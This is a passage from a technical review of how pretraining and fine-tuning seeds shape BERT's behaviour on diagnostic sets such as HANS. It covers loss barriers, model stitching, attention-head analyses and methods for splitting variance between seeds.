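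These differences are real but small. Among 50 runs, one would expect at least one pair to differ by more than a point on sketches. Accuracy on one set barely predicted accuracy on most of the others. The only sizeable correlation was between the sketches and another set that includes many sketch-like pictures, and accuracy on one explained only 14% of the variance in the other. The seeds seem to have given the networks different strengths rather than making some better overall.

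Jordan does not know why the variance rises. He cites a theory that, without pretraining, a network's behavior on inputs unlike any in its training data depends more on its random starting weights. His ImageNet networks were not pretrained, so his results fit the theory but do not show whether pretraining would remove the effect.

### Can noise explain the spread on HANS?

The variation on HANS is far too large for a finite test to explain. Luck would give scores on the subject-object swaps an SD of only 1.2 points. This figure comes from the formula for n independent questions, each with the same probability p of a correct answer:

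√(p(1 − p)/n)

The actual SD across the 100 BERT runs was 17 points, so independent errors account for only about 0.5% of the variance. This is probably an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that all the swaps are equally hard, and independent errors produce less variance if some swaps are reliably easier than others.

Failed training cannot explain the spread either. All 100 runs did about equally well on MNLI, and they used the standard-size BERT, in which Mosbach and colleagues observed no instability.

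Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, offer another explanation, which is that a run's errors on similar questions are not independent. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not. The variance of accuracy on N questions is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term comes from independent errors and shrinks as the test grows. The second adds up the covariances, which are positive when runs tend to get two questions right or wrong together. This term does not shrink when more questions of the same kind are added. If every pair of swaps had the same correlation, a correlation of about 0.19 would produce the SD of 17 points. Accuracy on the 1,000 swaps would then vary between runs about as much as accuracy on five unrelated questions.

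To measure the two terms, Zhou, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT ten times on MNLI and a similar data set. The table gives the square root of each term, in points. (The two parts add up as squares.)

| Test | Total SD | From independent errors | From correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS, both halves | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Reasoning about numbers, natural sentences | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
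| Reasoning about numbers, artificial sentences | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

The total for HANS is much smaller than 17 points because it averages all 30 templates, including many on which every run does about equally well. The last two rows suggest that artificial test sentences are largely responsible for the correlation, since both tests concern numbers. When the researchers plotted the correlations between HANS questions, they found clear blocks that matched the templates.

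They also considered whether the spread depends on exactly when training stops. Scores on HANS fluctuated throughout training, while scores on MNLI were steady, so they used 80% of HANS to choose the best saved copy from each run and tested it on the other 20%. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the SD between runs fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

Correlated errors explain how the scores can vary so much, but that does not mean the variation is noise. A run that distinguishes subjects from objects will tend to get all the swaps right, and one that ignores word order will tend to get them all wrong, so runs that follow different rules would produce correlated errors. Jordan proves that the distribution-wise variance equals the average covariance between two questions drawn at random. The correlated errors that Zhou, Nie and colleagues identify as the source of instability are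 therefore what he counts as a real difference between models. Under his formula, the SD on the swaps would still be almost 17 points.

The correlation limits what we can infer from a HANS score. Another 1,000 swaps from the same template would give each run nearly the same score, but another sentence construction might not. The lexical overlap heuristic fails on only five templates in HANS, so as a measure of how much a run relies on word overlap in general, the test is more like a sample of five than of 5,000. Zhou, Nie and colleagues recommend more varied tests for this reason, and also suggest reporting the two parts of the variance separately.

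Noise is therefore a good explanation for differences of a fraction of a point on ordinary tests, and failed training explains many of the large drops on small data sets. Neither explains the swaps, where successfully trained runs would still differ however many new examples they were tested on. But a covariance shows only that a run's answers change together, which could be because the run uses word order or because it is more likely to answer "non-entailment" to sentences of that form.

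## Whether runs that score differently follow different rules

On the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the worst of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs scored 5% and the best scored 55%. These two runs may have learned different rules, one based on sentence structure and one not. Or all 100 runs may mix the same two rules, with some runs relying more on structure than others. A developer could sort good runs from bad ones if the runs fall into separate kinds, but any cutoff would be arbitrary if they form a continuum.

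The scores rule out the simplest explanation, in which the high-scoring runs always use sentence structure. Such a run would score close to 100% on subject-object swaps, but the best run reached only 66%. Researchers have also compared the runs' weights and studied what happens inside the networks.

### Loss barriers and basins

Let A and B be the weights of two trained networks. Mixing them in the proportions α and 1 − α gives a third network, and moving α from 0 to 1 traces a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L on this line exceeds the weighted mean of the losses at its ends:

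barrier(A, B) = max over α of [L(αA + (1 − α)B) − (αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B))]

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the loss peaks at 0.7 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.3. Networks with no barrier between them lie in the same basin.

A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they follow different rules. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁w₂x, and the correct answer is x. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct answer for every input. The network halfway between them has the weights (0, 0) and always outputs 0, so there is a barrier between them.

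Networks can also follow different rules without a barrier between them. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ both always equal the correct answer in training. The weights (1, 0) use only x₁ and (0, 1) use only x₂, but every network on the line between them fits the training data perfectly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether barriers separate different rules in real networks.

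In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barriers between fine-tuned image classifiers. They fine-tuned the same pretrained network on chest X-rays, photographs, quick drawings and other images. Networks on the line between two runs did as well as the runs, and some did slightly better. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned runs were also much closer together. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two runs was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch.

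All of Neyshabur and colleagues' runs ended up in the same basin, which seems to support the view that pretraining settles the outcome. But they did not use a diagnostic set, so the runs could still have followed different rules, as in the example with x₁ and x₂. They also studied only images and noted that pretraining works differently for text.

### Two groups of BERT runs

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for loss barriers between McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. They began with the five runs that scored highest on the lexical overlap part of HANS and the five that scored lowest. For each pair of runs, they measured the loss on 512 ordinary MNLI pairs at ten equal steps along the straight line between the two runs' weights. Runs within each group were well connected, but there were large barriers between the groups.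 The two groups were therefore in different basins, even though all the runs had started from the same pretrained weights.

They then compared all 100 runs using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two runs and can reveal a bump that the ordinary barrier misses. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, it never rises above the ends, so the barrier is zero. But the loss at the third point is 0.25 above the mean of the second and fourth, so the convexity gap is 0.25. They used these gaps as distances and grouped the runs with spectral clustering, which groups items by how close they are to each other.

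The smaller cluster contained 12 runs, all with low scores on lexical overlap. The researchers repeated the analysis with 100 runs on QQP, in which the model judges whether two questions from Quora are duplicates, and 48 runs on CoLA, the grammaticality task. The table gives mean scores on a scale with a maximum of 100. Each task has its own performance measure.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
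|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS (reordered questions) | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA, sentences from the same sources as in training | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| CoLA, sentences from other sources | 53.7 | 57.6 (one run) |

Juneja and colleagues interpret the 12 MNLI runs as treating a sentence as an unordered set of words and the other 88 as sensitive to its structure. On this interpretation, the two clusters rely on different heuristics. The 88 runs tended to do worse on the constituent part of HANS, so they do not simply understand sentences better. They were more likely to infer "The actor slept" from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", apparently because "the actor slept" is a complete clause.

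However, the constituent scores do not quite fit a pure overlap rule. Every word of "The actor slept" also occurs in the premise, so a run that relied only on overlap would make the same mistake. The 12 runs must have used something else as well. They may have learned to associate words such as "if" with "non-entailment", which would require no knowledge of grammar.

Cluster membership also explains only about 29% of the variance in lexical overlap scores, as calculated from the clusters' means, sizes and SDs. The SD was 11.0 points in the larger cluster and 3.3 in the smaller one. Nearly all the remaining variance is among the 88 runs in the larger cluster, which supposedly share a rule.

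A run's position between the two clusters predicts its score better than cluster membership alone. Even when the researchers used only 256 MNLI pairs to measure the gaps, position and score had a correlation of magnitude 0.65, so position accounted for about 42% of the variance in score. The researchers note that the relationship is continuous. Runs in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave somewhat more like those in the smaller one, as one would expect from a graded mixture.

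The smaller cluster may also contain runs that are slightly worse in general. The clusters' means differ by 2.5 of the larger cluster's standard deviations (SDs) on MNLI, compared with 1.9 on lexical overlap. On QQP, the difference is 7 SDs on ordinary questions and 2.4 on PAWS, though Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS may not capture what distinguishes the QQP clusters. For MNLI, the best evidence against a difference in general quality is that the smaller cluster has better constituent scores.

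They also tested whether the low-scoring runs lay in sharper minima, but sharpness predicted HANS scores much less well than the clusters did. Differences in neuron order can create a barrier between otherwise identical networks, so they searched for a reordering that would align the runs better and found none. On QQP, they followed the runs through fine-tuning. Low-scoring runs near the boundary drifted toward the larger cluster, while those near the center of the smaller cluster moved closer to that center, as if trapped in its basin.

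### Where the pattern breaks down

On CoLA, 47 of the 48 runs were in one cluster. The remaining run scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, which fits the idea that separated runs behave differently, but one run is weak evidence. On MNLI, RoBERTa runs had barriers of about the same size without forming clear clusters. The clustering method still divided them into two groups, so finding two groups this way does not show that there are two kinds of run.

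Changing the fine-tuning method also removed most of the clustering. Juneja and colleagues tried the method that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which trains the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. The barriers between BERT runs became much smaller, but the distribution of lexical overlap scores shifted only slightly. If most of the spread in scores remains when the barriers shrink, separate basins can't be its main cause.

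Where there are barriers, they block only the straight path between two runs. The researchers found curved paths between low-scoring and high-scoring runs along which the MNLI loss hardly changed, although the loss on HANS rose to a peak. The two kinds of run therefore belong to one connected region of networks that do about equally well on MNLI but vary in their behavior on HANS.

It remains unclear why BERT runs have barriers between them when image classifiers don't. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may mostly combine local textures, whereas grammar connects words across a whole sentence. They also think barriers may explain why averaging the weights of several runs works less well for text than for images.

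### Joining the layers of two runs

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated where in the network the runs differ. From the 100 runs, they took the ten that scored highest on lexical overlap and the ten that scored lowest. For each pair of runs, they passed MNLI examples through the early layers of one and fed the activations, unchanged, into the remaining layers of the other. This technique, called model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's representations.

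Joining two runs from the same group reduced accuracy very little at any depth. Joining a high-scoring run to a low-scoring one also worked if the join was early, but accuracy fell considerably when the run that supplied the early layers made up more than 75% of the network. BERT has 12 layers, so these joins were within the last three. A direct comparison of the activations also showed that the two groups differed mainly in the later layers. Brown and colleagues conclude that all the runs build similar features and diverge toward word overlap or syntax only near the end of the network.

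Joins within each group succeeded even though every run started with a different random output layer. The last layers were incompatible only between groups, which suggests that the incompatibility is related to what the runs learned. The similarity of the early layers is less informative, because fine-tuning may have changed them little in any run.

But choosing the top ten and bottom ten runs creates two groups even if the 100 runs form a continuum. Brown and colleagues did not include the 80 runs in between, which would show whether compatibility changes gradually with the HANS score or drops suddenly at some point. A failed join shows that two runs encode something differently, but they may encode the same information in different forms.

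### Different scores from one set of weights

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, instead looked for differences inside a single run. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five passes over the data, and it scored 86.7% on subject-object swaps, more than any of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. They then searched the model for subnetworks, which are smaller sets of its parts that give nearly the same answers as the whole.

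The researchers removed attention heads from BERT, which has 144 of them. Each head controls how much the representation of a word draws on the other words. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output and kept the model's weights fixed. They searched for a set of heads whose removal would change the answers on MNLI as little as possible, and repeated the search with 12 random seeds.

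With half the parts removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their HANS scores differed widely, ranging from 4.1% to 50.2% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" followed by "The actor ran". The subnetworks also had different strengths. One scored 41.4% on the swaps and 18.0% on the "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. A single set of fine-tuned weights can therefore produce much of the variety that McCoy and colleagues saw across runs.

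Bhaskar and colleagues found that subnetworks with different behavior had many heads in common. Nine heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks and also in 12 smaller ones with 70% of the parts removed, which scored 74–76% on MNLI but almost always failed on HANS. If the searches had kept heads at random, we would not expect even one head to appear in all the smaller subnetworks. This overlap contradicts a prediction of one explanation, also used for late generalization in grokking, that the network contains separate parts for separate rules and training eventually selects one of them. Under that explanation, subnetworks with different behavior should share few heads.

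The researchers call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mostly link words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, and others link neighboring words. The next table shows the effect of removing some of these heads from the full network.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swaps | Prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% |
| One core head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% |
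| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% |

When the core was removed, the network lost nearly all its ability to handle the swaps. Removal should have helped on HANS if the core competed with a better rule. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that other heads build on the core's simple features to produce the better answers. Changes during fine-tuning support this. As the network improved on HANS, the smallest subnetwork that could match its HANS scores grew, but it should have shrunk if parts of the network were competing.

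The term "heuristic core" may still be misleading. Without the three heads, the network still labelled about 96% of the swaps "entailment", as the overlap heuristic predicts, so the heuristic evidently doesn't depend on those heads. They may be matching each word in the hypothesis with its counterpart in the premise, which a network would have to do before it could detect that the subject and object had changed places.

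This makes it less plausible that a 5% run and a 55% run follow unrelated rules. The better run may have the same basic features but more of the heads that use them to correct the heuristic. Different corrections would help with different constructions, and a run could have any number of them. This explanation would also fit the stitching results, since the heads with the largest effects are in the early layers, where the runs are interchangeable.

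However, Bhaskar and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning runs with different seeds, so they did not show that low-scoring runs contain the same core. Their results on QQP are indirect evidence that these runs might. When they fine-tuned BERT on QQP instead, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of these also belonged to the MNLI core. The heads may have matched repeated words before fine-tuning began, in which case all 100 runs would have started with them. The subnetworks are also artificial, because fine-tuning did not train the model to work with half its heads missing.

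RoBERTa gave similar but weaker results. It had 11 core heads, and removing the most important one reduced its score on the swaps from 99.4% to 89.8%. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, removing some core heads improved the score on the "if" sentences and removing others reduced it. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may learn to generalize differently.

### Predicting the rule from inside the network

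If runs follow different rules, we should be able to find signs of this inside a network before testing it on unusual data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in 270 small networks trained from scratch to classify strings of brackets. The networks differed in seed, number of layers and heads, and strength of weight decay. In the training data, a string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify these strings by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The diagnostic set contained strings such as "))((", which have equal totals but are not properly nested.

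All the networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On the diagnostic set, some scored close to 0% because they compared the totals, and others scored close to 100%. Another 18 networks scored about 55%. They gave nearly identical answers to individual strings, which they would not have done by guessing. They rejected every diagnostic string that began with a closing bracket, and about 55% of the strings did. An intermediate score can therefore come from a third rule rather than from a mixture of two.

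These networks could not have used the first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because it would have given many wrong answers there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, there may be no single rule that a network follows, because it can hold several and use different ones on different inputs.

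Of the 90 networks with three layers, 20 scored below 10%, 13 scored at least 90%, and 57 scored in between. The tests of individual answers identified a definite rule for the 18 networks at 55%, but most of the other intermediate scores have no such explanation. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the clusters as evidence that networks differ in which rule they follow rather than in how consistently they follow one.

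The researchers then tried to predict each network's behavior from its attention heads, using only ordinary strings. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the diagnostic set. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

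The researchers tested the method on new networks by measuring how often it ranked a network from the nesting cluster above one from outside it. Guessing would succeed half the time. The method, which uses the heads, succeeded 85% of the time, but predictions from the training settings alone (the number of layers and heads and the weight decay) succeeded 95% of the time. For combinations of layers and weight decay that the researchers had left out when fitting the predictions, the method succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 54% for the training settings.

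In a second experiment, which bears more directly on seeds, Li and colleagues examined 79 networks that differed essentially only in their seeds. The networks had learned to turn statements into questions, as in McCoy, Frank and Linzen's work. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that focused on the main verb's auxiliary in ordinary sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favored the right auxiliary in the diagnostic sentences. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too. The presence of such a head therefore gives some information about what the seed changed, but it is far from a reliable test.

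An attention head whose presence predicts which rule a network follows may not help carry out that rule. When the researchers made attention uniform throughout the bracket networks, those with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but those with another type followed it more. Removing the predictive heads from the question networks made almost no difference. Finding different heads in two runs therefore does not show that the runs work by different rules, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast behavior.

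### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

For BERT, the evidence fits a graded mixture better than two separate rules. The overlap cluster may be an exception, but even its boundary is gradual. Comparing answers to individual HANS pairs would be a stronger test than comparing average scores. If the runs differ only in how much weight they give to structure, a high-scoring run should also get right most of the pairs that a low-scoring run gets right. If they follow different rules, each should get some pairs right that the other gets wrong, in patterns that recur across seeds.

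The constituent scores show some reversal of this kind, since runs that scored low on lexical overlap tended to do better on them. But this could also happen if the runs differed only in how much they relied on word overlap as opposed to clause structure. Different strengths within each part of HANS would be harder to explain with a single scale. If some runs handled relative clauses well and conjunctions badly, and others did the reverse, the runs would have to differ in at least two respects, though they could still be mixtures of more than two components.

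Researchers could also repeat Bhaskar and colleagues' head-removal experiment on all 100 runs. If the low-scoring runs share the same core and lack only some later additions, the core heads should appear in every run, and the number of additional heads should rise steadily with the HANS score. If the runs follow different rules, the heads that matter should change abruptly between the low-scoring and high-scoring groups. Stitching together runs with mid-range scores would provide a similar check.

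The most demanding test would be to predict the runs' answers before anyone has collected them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine translation, where a model might use gender directly or use profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations fit the model's behavior and hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only their different predictions for OOD data can show which is right. For BERT, researchers could sort the runs by their weights or heads, predict how each would handle a sentence construction that is not in HANS, and then test it. Opposite answers from two groups of runs, as predicted, would favor separate rules, while answers that shifted gradually with a run's position between the groups would favor a mixture.

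## How much of the variation comes from each seed

The differences between BERT runs could come from the pretraining seed or the fine-tuning seed, whether the runs follow different rules or mix the same rules in different proportions. McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed. To compare the seeds' effects, researchers have to pretrain a model several times with different seeds, fine-tune each pretrained copy several times, and compare how much results vary within copies and between them.

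### Splitting the variance

Let Y be a run's score, P its pretraining seed and F its fine-tuning seed. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_P(E_F[Y | P]) + E_P[Var_F(Y | P)]

The first part is the variance in average score across pretraining seeds. The second is the variance among fine-tuning runs that share a pretraining seed, averaged over the pretraining seeds. The table gives a small example, with accuracies in percent.

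| Pretraining seed | First run | Second run | Average | Variance around that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 100 |

The four scores have a variance of 500. The averages for the two pretraining seeds, 20 and 60, have a variance of 400. The pretraining seed therefore accounts for 80% of the variance, and the remaining 20% comes from fine-tuning.

This calculation treats the four runs as the only ones that could have occurred. Real runs are a sample, and with only a few fine-tuning runs per seed, the pretraining seed looks more important than it is. Even if it had no effect at all, the averages of two runs would differ by luck. An average of n runs still contains one nth of the fine-tuning variance, so the correction is to subtract that amount:

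pretraining variance = variance of the averages − (fine-tuning variance)/n

Both variances on the right are sample variances, which divide by one less than the number of values. In the example, they are 800 and 200. The corrected pretraining variance is 800 − 200/2 = 700, and its share of the total is 700/900, or 78%.

Some papers report only a ratio called F, which is n times the variance of the averages divided by the fine-tuning variance. F is about 1 when the pretraining seed has no effect. The corrected share follows from it:

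share = (F − 1)/(F − 1 + n)

In the example, F is 8 and the share is again 78%. The formula also gives the same shares as Yang and Park, 89.9% and 73.6%, so the small number of fine-tuning runs did not inflate those figures.

### Single questions on familiar data

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* that the pretraining seed accounted for a much smaller share of the variation. They pretrained BERT in five sizes, from "mini" with 4 layers to large with 24, using ten seeds for each size. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks: MNLI, QQP, and SST-2, which involves classifying text from film reviews as positive or negative. To save compute, they pretrained on shorter passages than Google had, though for twice as many steps. Their standard-size and large models scored about 3 points lower on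 MNLI than Google's.

They split the variance separately for each test question. Let c be 1 if a run answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The error rate on that question then has three parts:

error rate = (1 − E[c])² + Var_P(E_F[c]) + E_P[Var_F(c)]

The first part, the squared bias, is large when runs reliably get the question wrong. The other two are the pretraining and fine-tuning variances. The table gives the averages over the MNLI questions, with the pretraining share calculated from the two variances.

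| BERT size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Pretraining share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 32% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 26% |
| Standard | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 19% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 14% |

Across the three tasks, the fine-tuning variance was 2 to 8 times the pretraining variance, and the ratio was higher for larger models. The correction for the small number of fine-tuning runs subtracts one fifth of the fine-tuning variance from the estimate of the pretraining variance. For the large model, this is 0.0086, so without the correction the estimate would have been more than double the corrected value of 0.007.

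Some of the decline in pretraining variance could result from higher accuracy alone, since a model that always answers correctly has no variance. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared model sizes on questions with the same squared bias. The large model still had less pretraining variance than the standard one on all three tasks, and larger models generally had more fine-tuning variance. The smaller models' ranking by pretraining variance depended on the task and on how the researchers measured error.

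The variances also predict how often two runs will disagree. For two runs with the same pretraining seed, the probability that exactly one answers a question correctly is twice the fine-tuning variance. For two runs with different pretraining seeds, it is twice the total variance. These rules give 8.6% and 10.0% for the large model, and the measured rates were 8.6% and 10.1%. Changing the fine-tuning seed alone therefore produces most of the disagreement, and changing the pretraining seed as well adds about 1.5 points.

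This much disagreement makes it hard to compare two models question by question. When Zhong and colleagues compared one large model with one standard-size model, the large one did worse on 4.5% of the questions. But two standard-size models with different fine-tuning seeds differed on about 8%, so the 4.5% could easily be chance. Zhong and colleagues therefore averaged each question's accuracy over all 50 runs of each size before comparing sizes. To estimate how many questions would show the larger size doing worse by chance, they made the same comparison between two groups that each contained half of the pretrained models of each size.

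By this method, the mini model beat the large one on at least 6% of the MNLI questions. That estimate assumes the 50 runs of each size are independent, but runs that share a pretrained model are not independent. When the researchers combined the five runs from each pretraining seed into one set of predictions, they had ten independent cases per size, and the estimate fell to about 4%. Wrong labels explain some of these reversals, but not all. An author checked a sample of questions without knowing which were reversals, and judged the label correct for 66% of the reversals and 86% of the other questions.

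### Total scores on shifted tests

D'Amour and colleagues had varied both seeds a year earlier, but measured accuracy on whole test sets. They pretrained the larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI. All 100 runs scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the familiar genres and between 83.8% and 84.7% on the new ones.

They then tested the runs on HANS and on a collection of stress tests, some of which change ordinary sentence pairs by adding spelling errors or empty phrases such as "and true is true". Scores on most of these tests varied much more than scores on MNLI. The paper gives F for each test, and the formula above, with n = 20, turns these into shares. (The caption of the paper's table describes F upside down, but the main text defines it correctly.)

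| Test | F | Pretraining share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, familiar genres | 1.71 | 3% |
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% |
| Reasoning about numbers | 12.02 | 36% |
| Negation, familiar genres | 19.62 | 48% |
| MNLI, new genres | 20.18 | 49% |
| Spelling errors, familiar genres | 25.11 | 55% |

Each seed's share of the variance differs greatly from test to test, even though the runs are the same. The share also doesn't measure how large the variation is. The pretraining seed accounts for about half of the variance on MNLI's new genres, but all the runs are within a point of each other on that test, so the choice of seed would hardly matter to a user.

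These shares are very uncertain because they depend on only five pretraining seeds. If the scores were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the HANS share would run from about 3% to 67%, but D'Amour and colleagues doubt that the scores meet the usual statistical assumptions. The experiment provides good evidence that both seeds matter, but only weak evidence of how much each contributes on HANS.

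MNLI accuracy was little help in choosing a run. Its rank correlation was 0.07 with accuracy on HANS and only about 0.4 even with accuracy on the spelling tests. Most of the stress tests were also weakly correlated with each other, so a run that did well on one did not reliably do well on the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues also compared the five pretrained models on StereoSet, which measures whether a model prefers sentences that fit social stereotypes. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. The five models varied less in how well they rejected nonsensical sentences, which is closer to the pretraining task, than in how strongly they preferred stereotypes.

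### Gender bias in 25 pretrained models

Sellam and colleagues released 25 pretrained models, the MultiBERTs, which give a more reliable estimate of the pretraining seed's effect. In their main case study, they trained five small classifiers on top of each model, with different starting weights and data orders. The classifiers' task was coreference, which here means working out whom a pronoun refers to.

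They tested the classifiers on 720 sentences about 60 occupations, with male, female and neutral pronouns. Besides accuracy, they measured gender bias as the correlation between each classifier's bias for an occupation and official US figures on the gender of workers in it. A correlation near zero means the classifier's treatment of pronouns doesn't follow those figures.

Accuracy was similar for all the pretraining seeds, at 62.6% ± 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have seen this variation in bias.

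To see how much of the range was due to pretraining, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five bias scores for each pretraining seed. These averages had an SD of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five runs drawn at random regardless of pretraining seed. The variance of the seed averages was thus nearly five times what it would have been if pretraining made no difference. This implies that the pretraining seed accounts for nearly all of the variance in the scores, although its share could be as low as two thirds because the published SDs are rounded.

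The researchers then trained 25 more classifiers for each of five pretrained models. Four of the models were closer together than they had appeared with the first five classifiers, which is the bias that the correction removes. The fifth still differed, with an average bias correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.37 for one of the others, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

However, this experiment may overstate how much of the variation comes from the pretraining seed in ordinary fine-tuning. Sellam and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed while they trained the classifier, so the classifier's seed could not change the representation. Ordinary fine-tuning updates those weights, so its seed can affect the outcome more.

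### The Multi-Bootstrap

When a score depends this much on the pretraining seed, a comparison between two training methods needs to allow for it. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. It estimates the uncertainty of an average score in four steps:

1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
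2. Draw a new set of test questions from the original set in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score for these seeds and questions, averaging over any fine-tuning runs that share a pretraining seed.
4. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the case study) and measure how much the average varies.

A researcher comparing two methods applied to the same pretrained models uses the same draws for both. This removes much of the noise, because a seed that starts with a high bias counts equally on both sides. Sellam and colleagues used this approach to test a remedy for gender bias. They briefly continued pretraining each model on text with the genders of some pronouns swapped. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and it fell in all but 0.1% of the draws.

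They also pretrained 25 new models on the altered text from start to finish, to see whether that would help. The average fell further, from 0.26 to 0.19, but this improvement disappeared or reversed in 13% of the draws. That figure would have been 0.5% if they had redrawn only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, and 5.3% if they had redrawn only the occupations. Ignoring either source of variation would have made the improvement look more certain than it was.

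The Multi-Bootstrap estimates how uncertain an average is, but dividing the variance between the two seeds requires the calculation at the start of this section.

### Why the studies give different shares

The pretraining seed accounts for 14–32% of the variation in Zhong and colleagues' MNLI results but at least two thirds in the gender-bias results. These figures are compatible because they describe different things. Zhong and colleagues measured whether a run answers a single question correctly, on data like the training data. The gender-bias score combines a model's behavior over many sentences, on a test unlike the training data.

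Combining questions can greatly change the share of variation that comes from each seed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and half of all pretraining seeds produce models that get each question right 60% of the time, while the other half produce models that do so 40% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning also adds independent random variation on each question. The table shows the variances.

| Measure | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Pretraining share |
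|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00024 | 98% |

The effects of the fine-tuning seed mostly cancel out over 1,000 questions, while the effects of the pretraining seed add up because they shift every answer in the same direction. The pretraining seed can therefore have a small effect on each answer and still account for nearly all of the variation in the total score.

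Much of the variation that Zhong and colleagues measured cancels out when accuracy is averaged over questions. The SD of their models' overall MNLI accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. If errors on different questions were independent, the variances on individual questions would produce an SD of about 0.23 points. Their split of the variation between seeds therefore mostly describes which questions a run happens to get wrong, and explains little about why one run is better than another.

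Combining questions increases the share of the variation that comes from whichever seed makes many answers change together. On HANS, the fine-tuning seed does this as well as the pretraining seed, as McCoy and colleagues' scores on subject-object swaps show. This may be why the pretraining seed's share in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment was lower for HANS than for spelling errors, though five pretraining seeds are too few to be sure.

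The change in test data also seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for single answers. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 models five times on MNLI and measured how often pairs of runs gave the same answer. The next table gives these figures as rates of disagreement. The pretraining share for single answers is the difference between the two rates divided by the second.

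| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 35% |
| HANS, both halves | 7.8% | 11.9% | 34% |
| HANS, pairs where the heuristics fail | 11.7% | 18.1% | 35% |

Runs disagree almost twice as often on the hard half of HANS as on MNLI, but the pretraining seed accounts for the same share of the disagreement on both. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that the pretraining seed matters more on HANS. It does add more disagreement there (6.4 points, compared with 3.5 on MNLI), but the fine-tuning seed's contribution grows in the same proportion.

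The share can also depend on the training recipe, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of BERT. Zhong and colleagues' standard-size model gave 19% on MNLI rather than 35%, despite having the same number of layers. They pretrained on shorter passages and fine-tuned for four passes over the data instead of three, and either change might have contributed.

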